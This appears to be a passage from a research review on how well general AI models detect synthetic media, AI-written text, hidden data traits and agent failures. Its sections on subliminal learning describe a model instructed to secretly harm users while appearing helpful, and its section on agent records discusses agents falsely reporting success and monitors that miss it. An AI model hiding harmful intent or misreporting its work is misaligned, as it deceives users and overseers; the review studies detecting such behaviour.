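People scored 79.2% on a sample of 250 pairs, while the five judges averaged 47.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best judge, scored 61.5%. It was close to people on speaking speed (88.9% against 91.0%) and slightly ahead on age, where people often disagreed with one another. SpeechJudge-7B came last with 33.8%, about the level of guessing. Its developers had trained it specifically to judge how natural speech sounds, but that skill apparently did not carry over.

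The audio models were consistently poor at recognising ties, often picking a winner when two recordings were equally good or equally bad. When only one recording had the requested emphasis, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 82.3% of the time, but it recognised only 19.3% of ties. People chose correctly 95.3% of the time and recognised 76.0% of ties. When judging style, GPT-4o Audio recognised only 3.8% of ties.

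Jeon and colleagues also conclude that the judges rely heavily on words when assessing style. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% when both recordings had the same transcript and 36.6% when the transcripts differed, while people did equally well on both. But judging from the published scores, ties probably explain much of this drop. SpeechJudge recognised only 1.7% of the style ties yet scored 65.6% on pairs with the same transcript, so fewer than half of those pairs can have been ties. If none of them were, Gemini's accuracy on pairs with different transcripts and a clear winner would be about 74%, and the words would account for only about 10 points of the 47-point drop.

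The order of the recordings can affect a judge's choice as much as their content. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, gave six judges each pair of recordings in both orders. When the two recordings were joined into one file, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking picked the same position every time. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, since the better recording was in that position half the time.

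One task was to decide which of two recordings had the same speaker as a third. ECAPA-TDNN, a specialised speaker-recognition model, got all 100 sets right. Gemini 3 Flash was right 88% of the time when it received the recordings in one file. When they arrived as separate files, it always chose the same position and scored 50%. An inability to tell the voices apart does not explain the low score, because the model usually did so when the same recordings were joined. ECAPA-TDNN's lead is not surprising, since automatic systems had previously beaten most untrained listeners at comparing voices.

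A specialist's output can mislead a general judge when it is wrong, which makes supplying it a risky remedy. On acted emotional speech with eight possible answers, a specialised classifier was 80% accurate, Audio Flamingo 3 68% and Gemini 3 Flash 47%. Park and colleagues then gave the judges a written description of each recording, including a deliberately wrong label attributed to a classifier. Even though the judges also had the audio, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 10% and GPT-Audio's fell from 29% to zero. Audio Flamingo 3 remained the most accurate, but its accuracy fell to 38%.

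When the wrong label concerned the language of the recording, four of the six judges ignored it and scored 97% or more. Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label only when they can't check it by listening. However, the judges could also check the language by reading, because the written description included a transcript. Five of them, or text-only substitutes for them, could name the language almost perfectly without any audio. Most judges still rejected wrong language labels when they had the audio but no transcript, so they could recognise the language from the recording. But language is a property of the words, and these models handle words better than other aspects of speech.

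### Why ranking whole systems is easier

Researchers nevertheless regularly use general models to judge speech. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), for example, uses Gemini 3 Pro to compare voice assistants, with a prompt to base its analysis on specific timestamps. The best argument for this practice comes from *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which compared a model's ranking of 13 speech systems with a ranking based on 508 human judgments. Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with different instructions, assessed the words, the sound quality and the manner of speaking, and then voted. The rank correlation between the model's ranking and the human one was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order.

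The same project found much weaker performance on single pairs. With a simple instruction, GPT-4o Audio scored 46.9% at telling which of two recordings was faster and 46.0% at telling whether two pronunciations matched. Joining the recordings into one file and adding four examples raised these scores to 55.3% and 66.5%, compared with 77.8% and 69.5% for people.

A poor judge of pairs can still be a good judge of systems because its errors can average out over many questions. Suppose system A is better than system B, and a judge prefers A's answer 60% of the time. Over the 82 instructions in the ranking test, A would win the majority about 96% of the time if the judge's errors were independent. A ranking also doesn't depend on the size of the differences between systems, so it can be right even when every individual score is distorted.

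Averaging removes only errors that favour no particular system. Manakul and colleagues found that the judges preferred longer answers, which would distort a ranking if one system usually gave longer answers than the others. This did not happen in their data, and the preference mostly affected pairs that people had rated as equal. Averaging also does not help someone decide whether a particular voice message is genuine.

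The correlation of 0.91 is also imprecise. With only 13 systems, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 0.97, and other combinations of model and instructions scored as low as 0.73. A judge can also achieve part of the correlation from the words alone, since people's preferences depended on the content of an answer as well as its sound. In a second test, where GPT-4o Audio reached 0.93, the human preferences came from written conversations that the researchers had converted to speech. A high correlation on this test shows that the model can follow spoken words but doesn't show whether it can judge a voice.

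On sound quality, where no system ranking was involved, general and specialised models were closer in accuracy. The best specialised model chose the more natural English recording 85.0% of the time, against 71.0% for GPT-4o Audio with examples. On noisy Mandarin, the gap narrowed to 77.5% against 74.5%. On synthetic Thai speech, which was unlike the specialised models' training data, GPT-4o Audio was slightly ahead, with 64.0% against 62.5%. It needed only a handful of labelled examples, while the specialised models were trained on many hours of human ratings.

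### Flaws that have names, and flaws that aren't there

General models might handle flaws better when people commonly describe those flaws in words, even if the flaws lie in the signal. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. The benchmark contains about 5,000 pairs of real and fake pictures, videos and voice recordings. It divides flaws into quality artifacts, such as blur, noise and flicker, and semantic artifacts, such as impossible anatomy and, in speech, unnatural intonation.

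In pictures and video, models were on average better at recognising several quality artifacts, such as blocky compression, than semantic ones, such as faulty anatomy or movement. GPT-5 correctly answered 68.4% of true-or-false questions about quality artifacts in pictures and 58.1% of those about semantic artifacts. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 48.0% on quality and 57.7% on semantic artifacts. The average also seems to conflict with the finding that a general model excelled on pictures with visible mistakes, but each of those pictures had at least five describable flaws, and one would have been enough to reveal a fake. Blockiness is also visible and has a familiar name, unlike the trace of a decompressor, so these results don't show that general models can detect traces that people cannot see or hear.

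*TriDF* also measures how often models report flaws that are not there, known as hallucinations. If R is the set of flaws a model lists and Y is the set that human annotators found, then

CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ Y| / |R|

Cover = |R ∩ Y| / |Y|

CHAIR is the share of the flaws listed by the model that the annotators did not confirm, and Cover is the share of the flaws listed by the annotators that the model also found. If a model lists five flaws in a cloned voice, the annotators list four, and two appear on both lists, CHAIR is 60% and Cover is 50%. A third measure, Hal, is the share of responses that contain at least one unconfirmed flaw.

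Jiang-Lin and colleagues told models that a picture was fake and asked them to list its flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 55% of the flaws that annotators had marked (Cover), but 54% of the flaws it listed were not ones they had marked (CHAIR). Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 64% of the marked flaws, but 62% of the flaws it listed were unconfirmed. At least 97% of each model's responses included an unconfirmed flaw. Some of these flaws may have been real, since annotators can miss things too.

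CHAIR is harder to interpret when the model must first decide whether the item is fake. If the model labels a fake as real, its score for that item is automatically 100%, even if it invented no flaws. A high average can come from missed fakes as well as invented flaws.

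## Does the limit apply to text and to records of what AI agents did?

Text reaches a language model with far less loss than pictures or sound. Software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or punctuation marks, so "watermark" might become "water" and "mark". The model receives a number for each token rather than individual letters, which helps explain why language models have sometimes miscounted the letters in a word. But the exact text can normally be rebuilt from the tokens, so they preserve every trace in it, unlike a resized picture or a spectrogram.

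A judge can still miss a trace that is spread over many tokens, because no single word reveals it. Detecting it requires correctly adding up hundreds of small preferences in word choice.

### A watermark without its key

Anyone who holds the secret key to a watermarked text can repeat the generator's split of the vocabulary at every token and count how often the text uses the favoured half. If g of the T tokens do, the distance from the expected count, in standard deviations, is

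z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

For 130 out of 200 tokens,

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

If we treat the tokens as independent, about one unmarked passage in 75,000 would score this high. With the same 65% share in 20 tokens, z is 1.3, and about one unmarked passage in eight would score at least that high. The score grows with the square root of the length, so even someone with the key may not be able to confirm a watermark in a short message.

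A reader without the key sees ordinary prose. Guessing keys doesn't help, because about 13 in every million wrong keys would fit the passage equally well by chance, and there are far more than a million possible keys. A prompted model fails here because it lacks the key, and a human expert would fail for the same reason.

### Recognising AI-written prose

Without a watermark they can check, judges must rely on other features of the text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 general models write 1,000 short texts each. Every model then judged all of these texts and 1,000 human texts on matching topics, without seeing any labelled examples.

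| Judges released in | Average accuracy | AI texts missed | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 (2 models) | 52.0% | 82–84% | 13.0% |
| 2024 to 2025 (5 models) | 60.5% | 40–48% | 36.5% |
| 2026 (8 models) | 93.7% | 6–13% | 3.6% |

The 2026 models scored from about 84% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 99.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test was fairly easy, since nobody had edited the AI texts or tried to disguise them. Newer models may also have seen some of the human texts in training, since those came from a collection published in 2024.

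The judges' explanations mostly cite features a person could point out, such as a formulaic structure or a lack of specific detail. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, 91.4% of the explanations mentioned structure when the model caught an AI text, compared with 33.3% when it missed one. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the task depends at least partly on visible style.

Models had no consistent advantage in recognising their own writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 5 points less accurate on its own texts than on those of other 2026 models, while MiMo V2.5 Pro was 6 points more accurate on its own. Google and Anthropic have announced text watermarks, but the models that did better on their own texts were not consistently the watermarked ones. Yuan and colleagues could not always confirm whether a model's texts carried a watermark, so this is only weak evidence that models can't detect their own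 developers' watermarks.

Statistical detectors use a language model differently. Instead of asking for its opinion, they take the probability it assigns to each token and average the logarithms:

L = (1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Generated text tends to score higher because generators favour probable tokens. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) tested this method and nine other detectors on 362 texts. People had written most of them with an AI model while software recorded where every word came from. The detectors had to flag texts in which AI had supplied at least half of the tokens.

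Two commercial detectors trained on labelled texts, Pangram and GPTZero, did well, with F1 scores of 93.2% and 90.8%, though they wrongly flagged 15.5% and 11.5% of the mainly human texts. Seven of the eight open detectors flagged more than 95% of the mainly human texts. One of these seven, the average-probability method, still ranked the texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.815, so much of its error came from an unsuitable threshold.

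Dycke and colleagues tested no prompted judges, and Yuan and colleagues tested no trained detectors, so their results can't show which approach is better. But the 2026 models were accurate enough to rule out a general inability to recognise AI-written prose.

### Ratings without comments

A judge can't use writing style when it is checking only ratings. In *Who's Your Judge?*, detectors had to recognise a language model's ratings from groups of four ratings and the rated items, without any written comments. The four datasets included scores from peer reviews for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

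When prompted to decide, Qwen3-8B had an average AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. A small classifier trained for the task averaged 0.92 using the ratings, simple measurements of the rated text such as length and readability, and Qwen3-8B's own ratings of the same items. The model's output could therefore be useful to a trained classifier even though the model could not make the decision correctly itself.

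More ratings made detection easier. On one dataset, the trained classifier's F1 score rose from 63.9% with one rating to 85.0% with 16. Detection also depended on knowing the judge's rating patterns. On another dataset, the classifier's F1 score fell from 99.8% to 66.9% when the ratings came from ten different models.

The classifier had a large advantage because it learned from more than 60,000 labelled examples in each dataset. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, so its failure is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

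### Traits hidden in numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or person, then asked it only to continue lists of numbers. They removed badly formatted answers and used 10,000 of the rest to fine-tune a "student" that started as a copy of the same model.

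After training on numbers from a teacher model instructed to love Donald Trump, a student model based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers to questions about preferences, compared with about 0.06% for a control student whose teacher had no such instruction. Yet a simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers from a teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

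The effect is real but fragile. One model, Ministral 8B, hardly showed it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% without a system prompt. However, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the data often failed to stop the transfer.

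Prompted models have trouble detecting the hidden trait in such data. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found a prompted model could not meaningfully distinguish data produced with two different hidden traits. Amram ran a similar test with an Olmo 3 model, telling it to love either owls or trains before it generated number sequences. Olmo itself and GPT-4.1 were then shown both instructions and had to say which one had been used to generate the numbers. Across 30 sequences, Olmo had an AUROC of 0.61 and GPT-4.1 had 0.68.

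Amram then used a language model as a measuring instrument. The base model, the version of Olmo before its training as an assistant, calculated how probable each sequence x was after a description of an owl-loving assistant and after a description of a train-loving one:

Λ(x) = log P(x | owls) − log P(x | trains)

The AUROC was only 0.62 for one sequence but 0.96 for the sum over 30, about what we would expect if each sequence gave a weak, independent clue. An AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a d′ of 0.43, and 30 such clues together have a d′ of 0.43 × √30 ≈ 2.4, or an AUROC of about 0.95.

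Prompted judges can also link a trace to the wrong source. When the choice was between the owl instruction and no special instruction, GPT-4.1's AUROC over 30 sequences was 0.21 and Olmo's was 0.02. Something in the numbers clearly affected Olmo's answers, because reversing its ranking would have separated the two sources almost perfectly, and far better than the base model did (AUROC 0.70).

The judges did better at telling owl numbers from eagle numbers. Both scored about 0.77, and the base model scored 0.84. Olmo's own probabilities, calculated with the real instructions, separated the two sources perfectly with only ten sequences. Olmo therefore contained enough information for a perfect answer, but extracting it required running the model once with each instruction and comparing the probabilities. A model doesn't do that calculation when it just reads the numbers and gives an answer.

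The same method worked on ordinary-looking advice. Amram told Olmo that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully, then removed any answer that seemed suspicious. Over 30 answers, the base model separated this advice from normal advice with an AUROC of 0.94, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

These tests told the judges which two explanations to consider. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the hidden instruction without any candidates. For a true instruction s* and a guess s, the average loss (how badly the guess predicts the numbers) is

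L(s) = H(s*) + KL(s* ‖ s)

H(s*) is the randomness that remains even with the true instruction, so it doesn't depend on the guess. KL(s* ‖ s) measures how much the model's predictions with the guessed instruction differ from its predictions with the true one, and it is zero when the guess is right. With enough data, the model can't predict the numbers better with any other instruction than with the true one.

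Hu and colleagues first had GPT-5.4-mini search for instructions over many rounds, using samples of the numbers and the losses of its earlier guesses. It did not name the right animal in any of 20 runs. For numbers from a cat-loving teacher, one proposal described a strict solver of number puzzles.

Their own method, SALVE, named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It adjusts the numbers that would normally represent an instruction inside the model until the model predicts the data well. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences with the lowest loss. SALVE sometimes recovered the trait from data that had not changed a student's preferences, so data can contain a trace of the trait even when the transfer fails.

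In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait in the student's weights instead. They trained copies of one model on different tasks from the same teacher and searched for a change that all the copies shared. This recovered the animal preferences without anyone guessing the trait first.

### Agents that wrongly report success

Checking whether an AI agent did its job should require none of these methods. The agent's record lists the request, each action and its result in readable text. A false success is a semantic inconsistency in which the agent says it has finished the job when it hasn't, for example by announcing a refund that never reached the database.

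Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 records from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation that measures success by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted these failures by phrases in the closing message, such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and counted 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A manual check of 200 records agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

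Five models then judged about 200 records, about half of them false successes and the rest real ones. The table shows their AUROC under three of the conditions.

| Judge | Full record | Closing message removed | Full record plus task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
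| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

Other approaches, including a checklist and a turn-by-turn review, scored at most 0.605. The task specification listed the actions the agent should have taken, and the agent had not seen this list. A detector that Advani trained to recognise patterns of words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks not in its training data.

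The judges missed evidence that was in the prompt, unlike a pixel trace that resizing has removed. Finding it didn't require a secret key or a sum over thousands of tokens. With the specification, a judge could compare the required actions with the recorded ones and name the missing step, but the specification raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.632 and didn't help Llama.

Confident wording seems to be part of the reason. Three judges rated failures as much less likely to be failures when the agent claimed to have finished than when it admitted a problem. The judges may also have lacked some evidence, because Advani shortened long actions and results for the detectors, and the judges may have read the same shortened records.

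The detector doesn't check the facts either. Its most useful features include "has been" and "successfully", which are among the phrases Advani used to define false successes. Real successes did not have to contain such phrases, which probably made the detector's task easier. It did nearly as well without the closing message, but that test apparently let the same tasks appear in both training and testing, so the detector could have learned which tasks usually fail. When Advani trained it on airline records and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly above the best judge.

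Advani also reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of records would uncover 72% of false successes with the detector but only 13% with the best judge. These figures are not comparable, because the detector appears to have been tested on the full collection, where about 7% of the relevant records were false successes, and the judge on the small sample, where nearly half were. Reviewing 10% of that sample could uncover at most about 21% of its false successes, even with a perfect judge.

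The tau2-bench scores are much better evidence that these judges have trouble recognising failure than the scores from a second benchmark, AppWorld, even though the apparent gap on AppWorld is larger (0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for a trained detector). The judges' test on AppWorld contained only failed tasks, half of them false successes and half honest failures, and the judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task. A perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 0.50. The tau2-bench scores do, however, come from models released by 2025.

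Advani's detector takes about 1.2 milliseconds per record, compared with about 4 seconds for a judge. A probe that reads the agent's activations, the numbers its model computes as it works, also takes little computation. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a linear probe on one layer might add about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a separate prompted monitor of the same size would need about 7 billion. Probes might also be more accurate than prompted monitors, because they have recovered information about blurred pictures and speakers' voices that the models' answers did not reflect. But those experiments did not involve monitoring agents, and Advani's detector reads text, so its accuracy doesn't show how accurate a probe would be. A probe also requires access to the agent's activations and, usually, labelled examples. If the agent did not detect that a refund had failed, its activations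 may not reveal the failure, whereas a query to the database would.

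## Can a model's description of an artifact be trusted?

A model can give a false reason for a correct verdict, as when it correctly flags a portrait as fake but cites a normal earring as the evidence. Readers may give that reason as much weight as the verdict. A model can also wrongly call a fake image real and add a confident paragraph about natural light, which may persuade a reader who would have doubted the verdict alone.

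Even an accurate description may not support the model's verdict. Hair is often blurred in real portraits, so blurred hair is weak evidence that an image is AI-generated. A model's description may also include the blurred hair when something else in the image led to its answer.

Low-level artifacts make the problem worse. A decompressed photograph may have no flaw that anyone could point to, so a model asked to describe a flaw must either report none or invent one. In tests by Jiang-Lin and colleagues, nearly every response listed a flaw that annotators had not marked.

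### Ten portraits checked by hand

Salamon and colleagues checked the explanations of the six models whose accuracy they had measured. Each model judged the same ten portraits (five real, five generated) five times. One researcher then compared the explanations with the pictures. A correct verdict counted as "Correct + Reasonable" if the model cited genuine cues, and as a hallucination if it cited nonexistent flaws. Gemini 3's safety filter blocked one photograph, which left 48 usable answers per model.

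| Model | Right verdict, reasonable explanation | Wrong verdict | Share judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 3 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 37 | 11 | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 37 | 11 | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 17 | 64.6% |
| Seed 1.6 | 29 | 19 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 20 | 58.3% |

The researcher found no hallucinations, so each model's share of valid explanations equals its accuracy. Salamon and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine forensic reasoning, but the 207 approved explanations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because repeated runs on one picture tend to produce the same reasons, especially for Gemini, which ran at temperature 0. If each picture counts once, finding no hallucinations in ten pictures is compatible with a true hallucination rate as high as 26%. There was also less to invent for the half of the pictures that were photographs, since a correct answer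 there mostly reports an absence of flaws. Salamon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single auditor risks confirmation bias.

Four of the six models called one picture from GPT-Image-1.5 real in all five runs, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 identified it as generated, citing blurred hair and an implausible background. According to Salamon and colleagues, every wrong verdict came with coherent reasoning. If right and wrong verdicts both come with sensible explanations, a reader can't tell them apart by the quality of the explanation.

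### Which explanations people prefer

*Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured how people rate such explanations. Seven models judged 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures and explained their verdicts. Annotators then saw a picture with two of the explanations and chose the better one, or marked them as a tie or as both bad. They considered invented details, missed flaws, relevance and logic, and were instructed to disregard the one-word verdict. The table shows four of the models.

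| Model | Fakes caught | Photographs accepted | Comparisons won (ties excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.2% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4% | 98.6% | 89.6% |
| o3 | 78.0% | 99.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 94.2% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o gave the most accurate verdicts of the seven models but lost two thirds of its comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged 21% of the pictures but lost fewer than 6% of its comparisons, so annotators must often have preferred its explanation when its verdict was wrong. In a smaller test, human-written explanations won 49% of their comparisons and ranked below those of both Gemini models, perhaps because they were shorter and less detailed.

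A well-liked explanation is therefore a poor sign of a correct verdict. The annotators weren't necessarily fooled, since their job was to grade the argument. But a developer who trained a detector on such preferences could improve its explanations without making it better at detection.

*Unlocking the Forgery Detection Potential of Vanilla MLLMs* (2025) reports a similar gap on edited pictures. GPT-5's explanations scored 4.94 out of 5 for readability and 1.26 for accuracy, even though GPT-5 also did the scoring.

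Some of the explanations that Yang and colleagues collected described the image accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One mentioned gibberish on a no-parking sign but attributed it to someone altering the sign in an otherwise genuine photograph. Another cited traffic lights and a bicycle lane as proof that a street was real, though an image generator can produce both.

### Asking a second model to check

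Developers often use another model to grade explanations, because people are slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues tested the same seven models in this role. Where the annotators had picked a winner, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them 88.8% of the time. Two people who annotated the same 100 comparisons agreed on 98.3% of those where both picked a winner. The human figure excludes comparisons where only one person picked a winner, but a judge that answered "tie" was marked wrong, so the real gap is probably smaller. With all four answers allowed, the best judge matched the annotators 68.9% of the time, and the two people matched each other 68.0%.

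A judge could also score well here without looking at the pictures, by preferring the long, detailed style of the two Gemini models. The published win counts imply that these models won at least 92% of their decided comparisons with the other five models, and such comparisons make up more than half of the total.

Bagaria (2025) looked more closely at what a judge contributes in *INSIGHT*, a system for explaining fakes in very small or degraded pictures. The system enlarges the picture, marks suspicious regions, and matches them with descriptions of known flaws. A vision-language model then writes the explanation, and a second one acts as judge, rejecting claims that the picture doesn't support.

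In one comparison, Bagaria used the judge alone, and its only task was to comment on another model's account. The full system described a wall texture that repeated about every 40 pixels, while the judge's comment was that the repetition "seems plausible but not strongly justified". This comment pointed out a weak argument but added no evidence. By the data-processing inequality, a judge that receives only the account can't get more information about the picture than the account contains.

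A judge that also sees the picture has another source of information. Removing the judge from the full system lowered an automatic explanation-quality score from 81.4 to 68.5. Detection stayed at an AUROC of 0.915, as expected, because the judge only filters explanations. On three datasets, the judge was between 84% and 91% accurate and approved unsupported explanations in 7% to 12% of cases. If those percentages are of all explanations, about three quarters of its errors were approvals of unsupported explanations.

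Some of INSIGHT's showcase explanations are doubtful. One describes a pattern repeating about every 40 pixels in both the wall and the road of a street scene, but the original images in that collection are only 32 pixels wide. The figure might refer to the enlarged copies, though enlarging software can itself create repeated texture. Specific numbers make an explanation sound like a measurement, even if nothing in the system measured the distance.

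### Do explanations improve detection?

An explanation might still be useful if producing it, or learning from it, made the verdict more accurate. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReAlign*, tested the second possibility. They rewarded a vision-language model for correct verdicts, collected the reasoning it wrote, and had human experts correct the texts. They then trained a version of the image encoder CLIP to do two things at once: classify pictures as real or fake, and match each picture with its own text. If vᵢ stands for a picture and tᵢ for its text in a batch of N pairs, half of the matching loss is

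L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ) ]

One half of the loss is small when each picture is closer to its own text than to the other texts, and the other half makes the same comparison from text to picture. The finished detector takes only the picture as input and doesn't generate text.

The table shows accuracy on 10,000 images, with fakes from five recent generators whose images were not in the detector's training data. "Label" means the sentence "This is a real image" or "This is a fake image".

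| Text used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and label | 97.1% |
| Reasoning only | 96.9% |
| No text | 93.7% |
| Caption and label | 91.6% |
| Label only | 91.3% |
| Caption only | 88.3% |

Reasoning texts added 3.4 points, while captions and bare labels hurt more than they helped. The encoder evidently learned something from text about flaws that it didn't learn from ordinary descriptions. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model's reasoning from that of the experts' corrections, and it doesn't show that a model does better when it writes out its reasons before answering. Sharma and colleagues found that Qwen did worse when told to list flaws first. Huang and colleagues describe the reasoning texts as insensitive to low-level artifacts, so the gain probably came from text about semantic errors or visible style.

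### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* takes a different approach with FOX, a system that fixes the verdict before any training on explanations begins. First, the encoder DINOv3 (a newer version of DINOv2) and a small classifier learn to separate real from generated pictures using labels alone. The researchers then freeze both. Next, another network learns to convert the frozen encoder's output into numbers that represent the meaning of a written explanation. Finally, a small vision-language model, whose training cannot change the verdict, receives the picture, the word "real" or "fake", and four lists of those numbers, and writes the explanation.

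FOX is a strong detector, with an average AUROC of 0.974 on 14 generators absent from its training data, compared with 0.937 for the best rival trained on the same data. It reached 0.973 on pictures from Nano Banana Pro and 0.907 on those from GPT-Image-2. Across a wider set of 33 generators its average was 0.961, but on FLUX.2 Klein it scored 0.536, barely above chance. It ranked pictures from Adobe Firefly well, with an AUROC of 0.900, but was only 58.7% accurate on them at the standard threshold.

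Training detection and explanation together lowered the average AUROC on unseen generators from 0.974 to 0.934 and made the explanations worse. The detector in *ReAlign* did gain from text, but it only had to match finished texts rather than write them, and its training weighted classification eight times as heavily as matching. Even there, learning the two tasks one after the other cut accuracy to 84.1%. Whether text helps a detector seems to depend heavily on how the training uses it.

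Freezing the verdict protects detection, but it doesn't make the explanation true. To test whether FOX's explanations depend on the particular picture, the researchers gave the writing model the four lists from another picture of the same class. Similarity to the reference explanations fell from 72.1 to 68.9 out of 100, so the lists carry some information about the individual picture. But the score was also about 69 without any lists, so most of the similarity came from elsewhere. The references were themselves written automatically, and an explanation can resemble one without being correct. The researchers say that their design doesn't establish a causal link between the text and the classifier's computation. Tan (2026), in *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection*, criticises earlier explanations for the same reason, calling them "merely post-hoc verbalizations"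 of results already decided.

FOX's writing model also has to justify whatever verdict it receives, so its explanations can't indicate that the verdict is wrong. When the detector wrongly flagged photographs of a cyclist and a chef, the explanations cited motion blur and low-light grain as signs of synthetic skin. When it wrongly judged an edited picture of a birthday cake to be real, the explanation cited the bumpy frosting and missed the flat lettering that revealed the edit.

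### Explanations that a reader can check

Explanations can still be useful for semantic errors, because a reader can often check the claim directly. If a model flags gibberish on a sign, anyone can look at the sign, so the model's general reliability hardly matters. The reader also knows where to look, which saves time with a crowded picture or a long video.

An explanation is easier to check when it consists of separate claims. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) studies models that screen pictures for harmful content. It splits each explanation into single visual facts and compares each fact with the picture. It separately counts cases where the description is right but the stated reason for calling the picture harmful is wrong. *ForgeryVCR* (2026) checks an explanation against the picture, maps produced by forensic tools, and the final verdict, and flags it if it disagrees with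 any of them. Another vision-language model does this checking, so it may approve a claim about a detail that it can't perceive either.

When a model's description identifies a particular region, an investigator can also test whether that region influenced the verdict. Suppose a model labels a picture fake, and its explanation is that a hand is distorted. The investigator could cover the hand and run the model again, then cover an area of the same size elsewhere in a fresh copy. If a verdict of "fake" becomes less likely only when the hand is covered, the hand probably influenced the original verdict.

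Investigators can measure the value of a reason that a model often gives by using the likelihood ratio, which forensic scientists use to compare voices. If a model mentions "unnaturally smooth skin" for 60% of generated portraits and 50% of genuine ones, the ratio is 1.2, and the mention would raise a 50% chance that a portrait is fake to only 55%. A reason given for 20% of generated portraits and 1% of genuine ones has a ratio of 20 and would raise the same chance to 95%. To find these rates, investigators need to test the model on pictures already known to be generated or genuine.

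A reader can't check a low-level trace by looking, however precisely the model locates it. "The noise in the upper left corner is inconsistent" may be true, but the reader would need an instrument to confirm it. The reader can learn more about such a trace from a detector's score and its measured error rate on similar files than from a paragraph of description.

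## Can training or tools give a general model the missing perception?

A developer who wants a detector's accuracy and a general model's flexibility can reword the request, retrain the model, or connect it to forensic tools. Rewording takes almost no effort, while retraining needs labelled data and can damage abilities the model already has. Neither can restore detail lost when an image is resized, but a tool that opens the original file can still use that detail.

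### Starting the model's answer

A language model generates each token of its answer based on the ones before it, so a developer can write the first few words and let the model continue. Kachwala, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Guided Thinking for zero-shot detection of AI-generated images*, tried this with three open vision-language models on 28,420 pictures, including fakes from 16 generators. They asked the models whether each picture was real and began the answer with "Let's examine the style and the synthesis artifacts". For comparison, they also let the models answer freely or began the answer with "Let's think step by step".

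The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, on 5,000 photographs and 5,000 fakes from GenImage.

| Model | Free answer | "Step by step" | "Style and synthesis artifacts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 45% | 54% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 61% | 57% | 71% |

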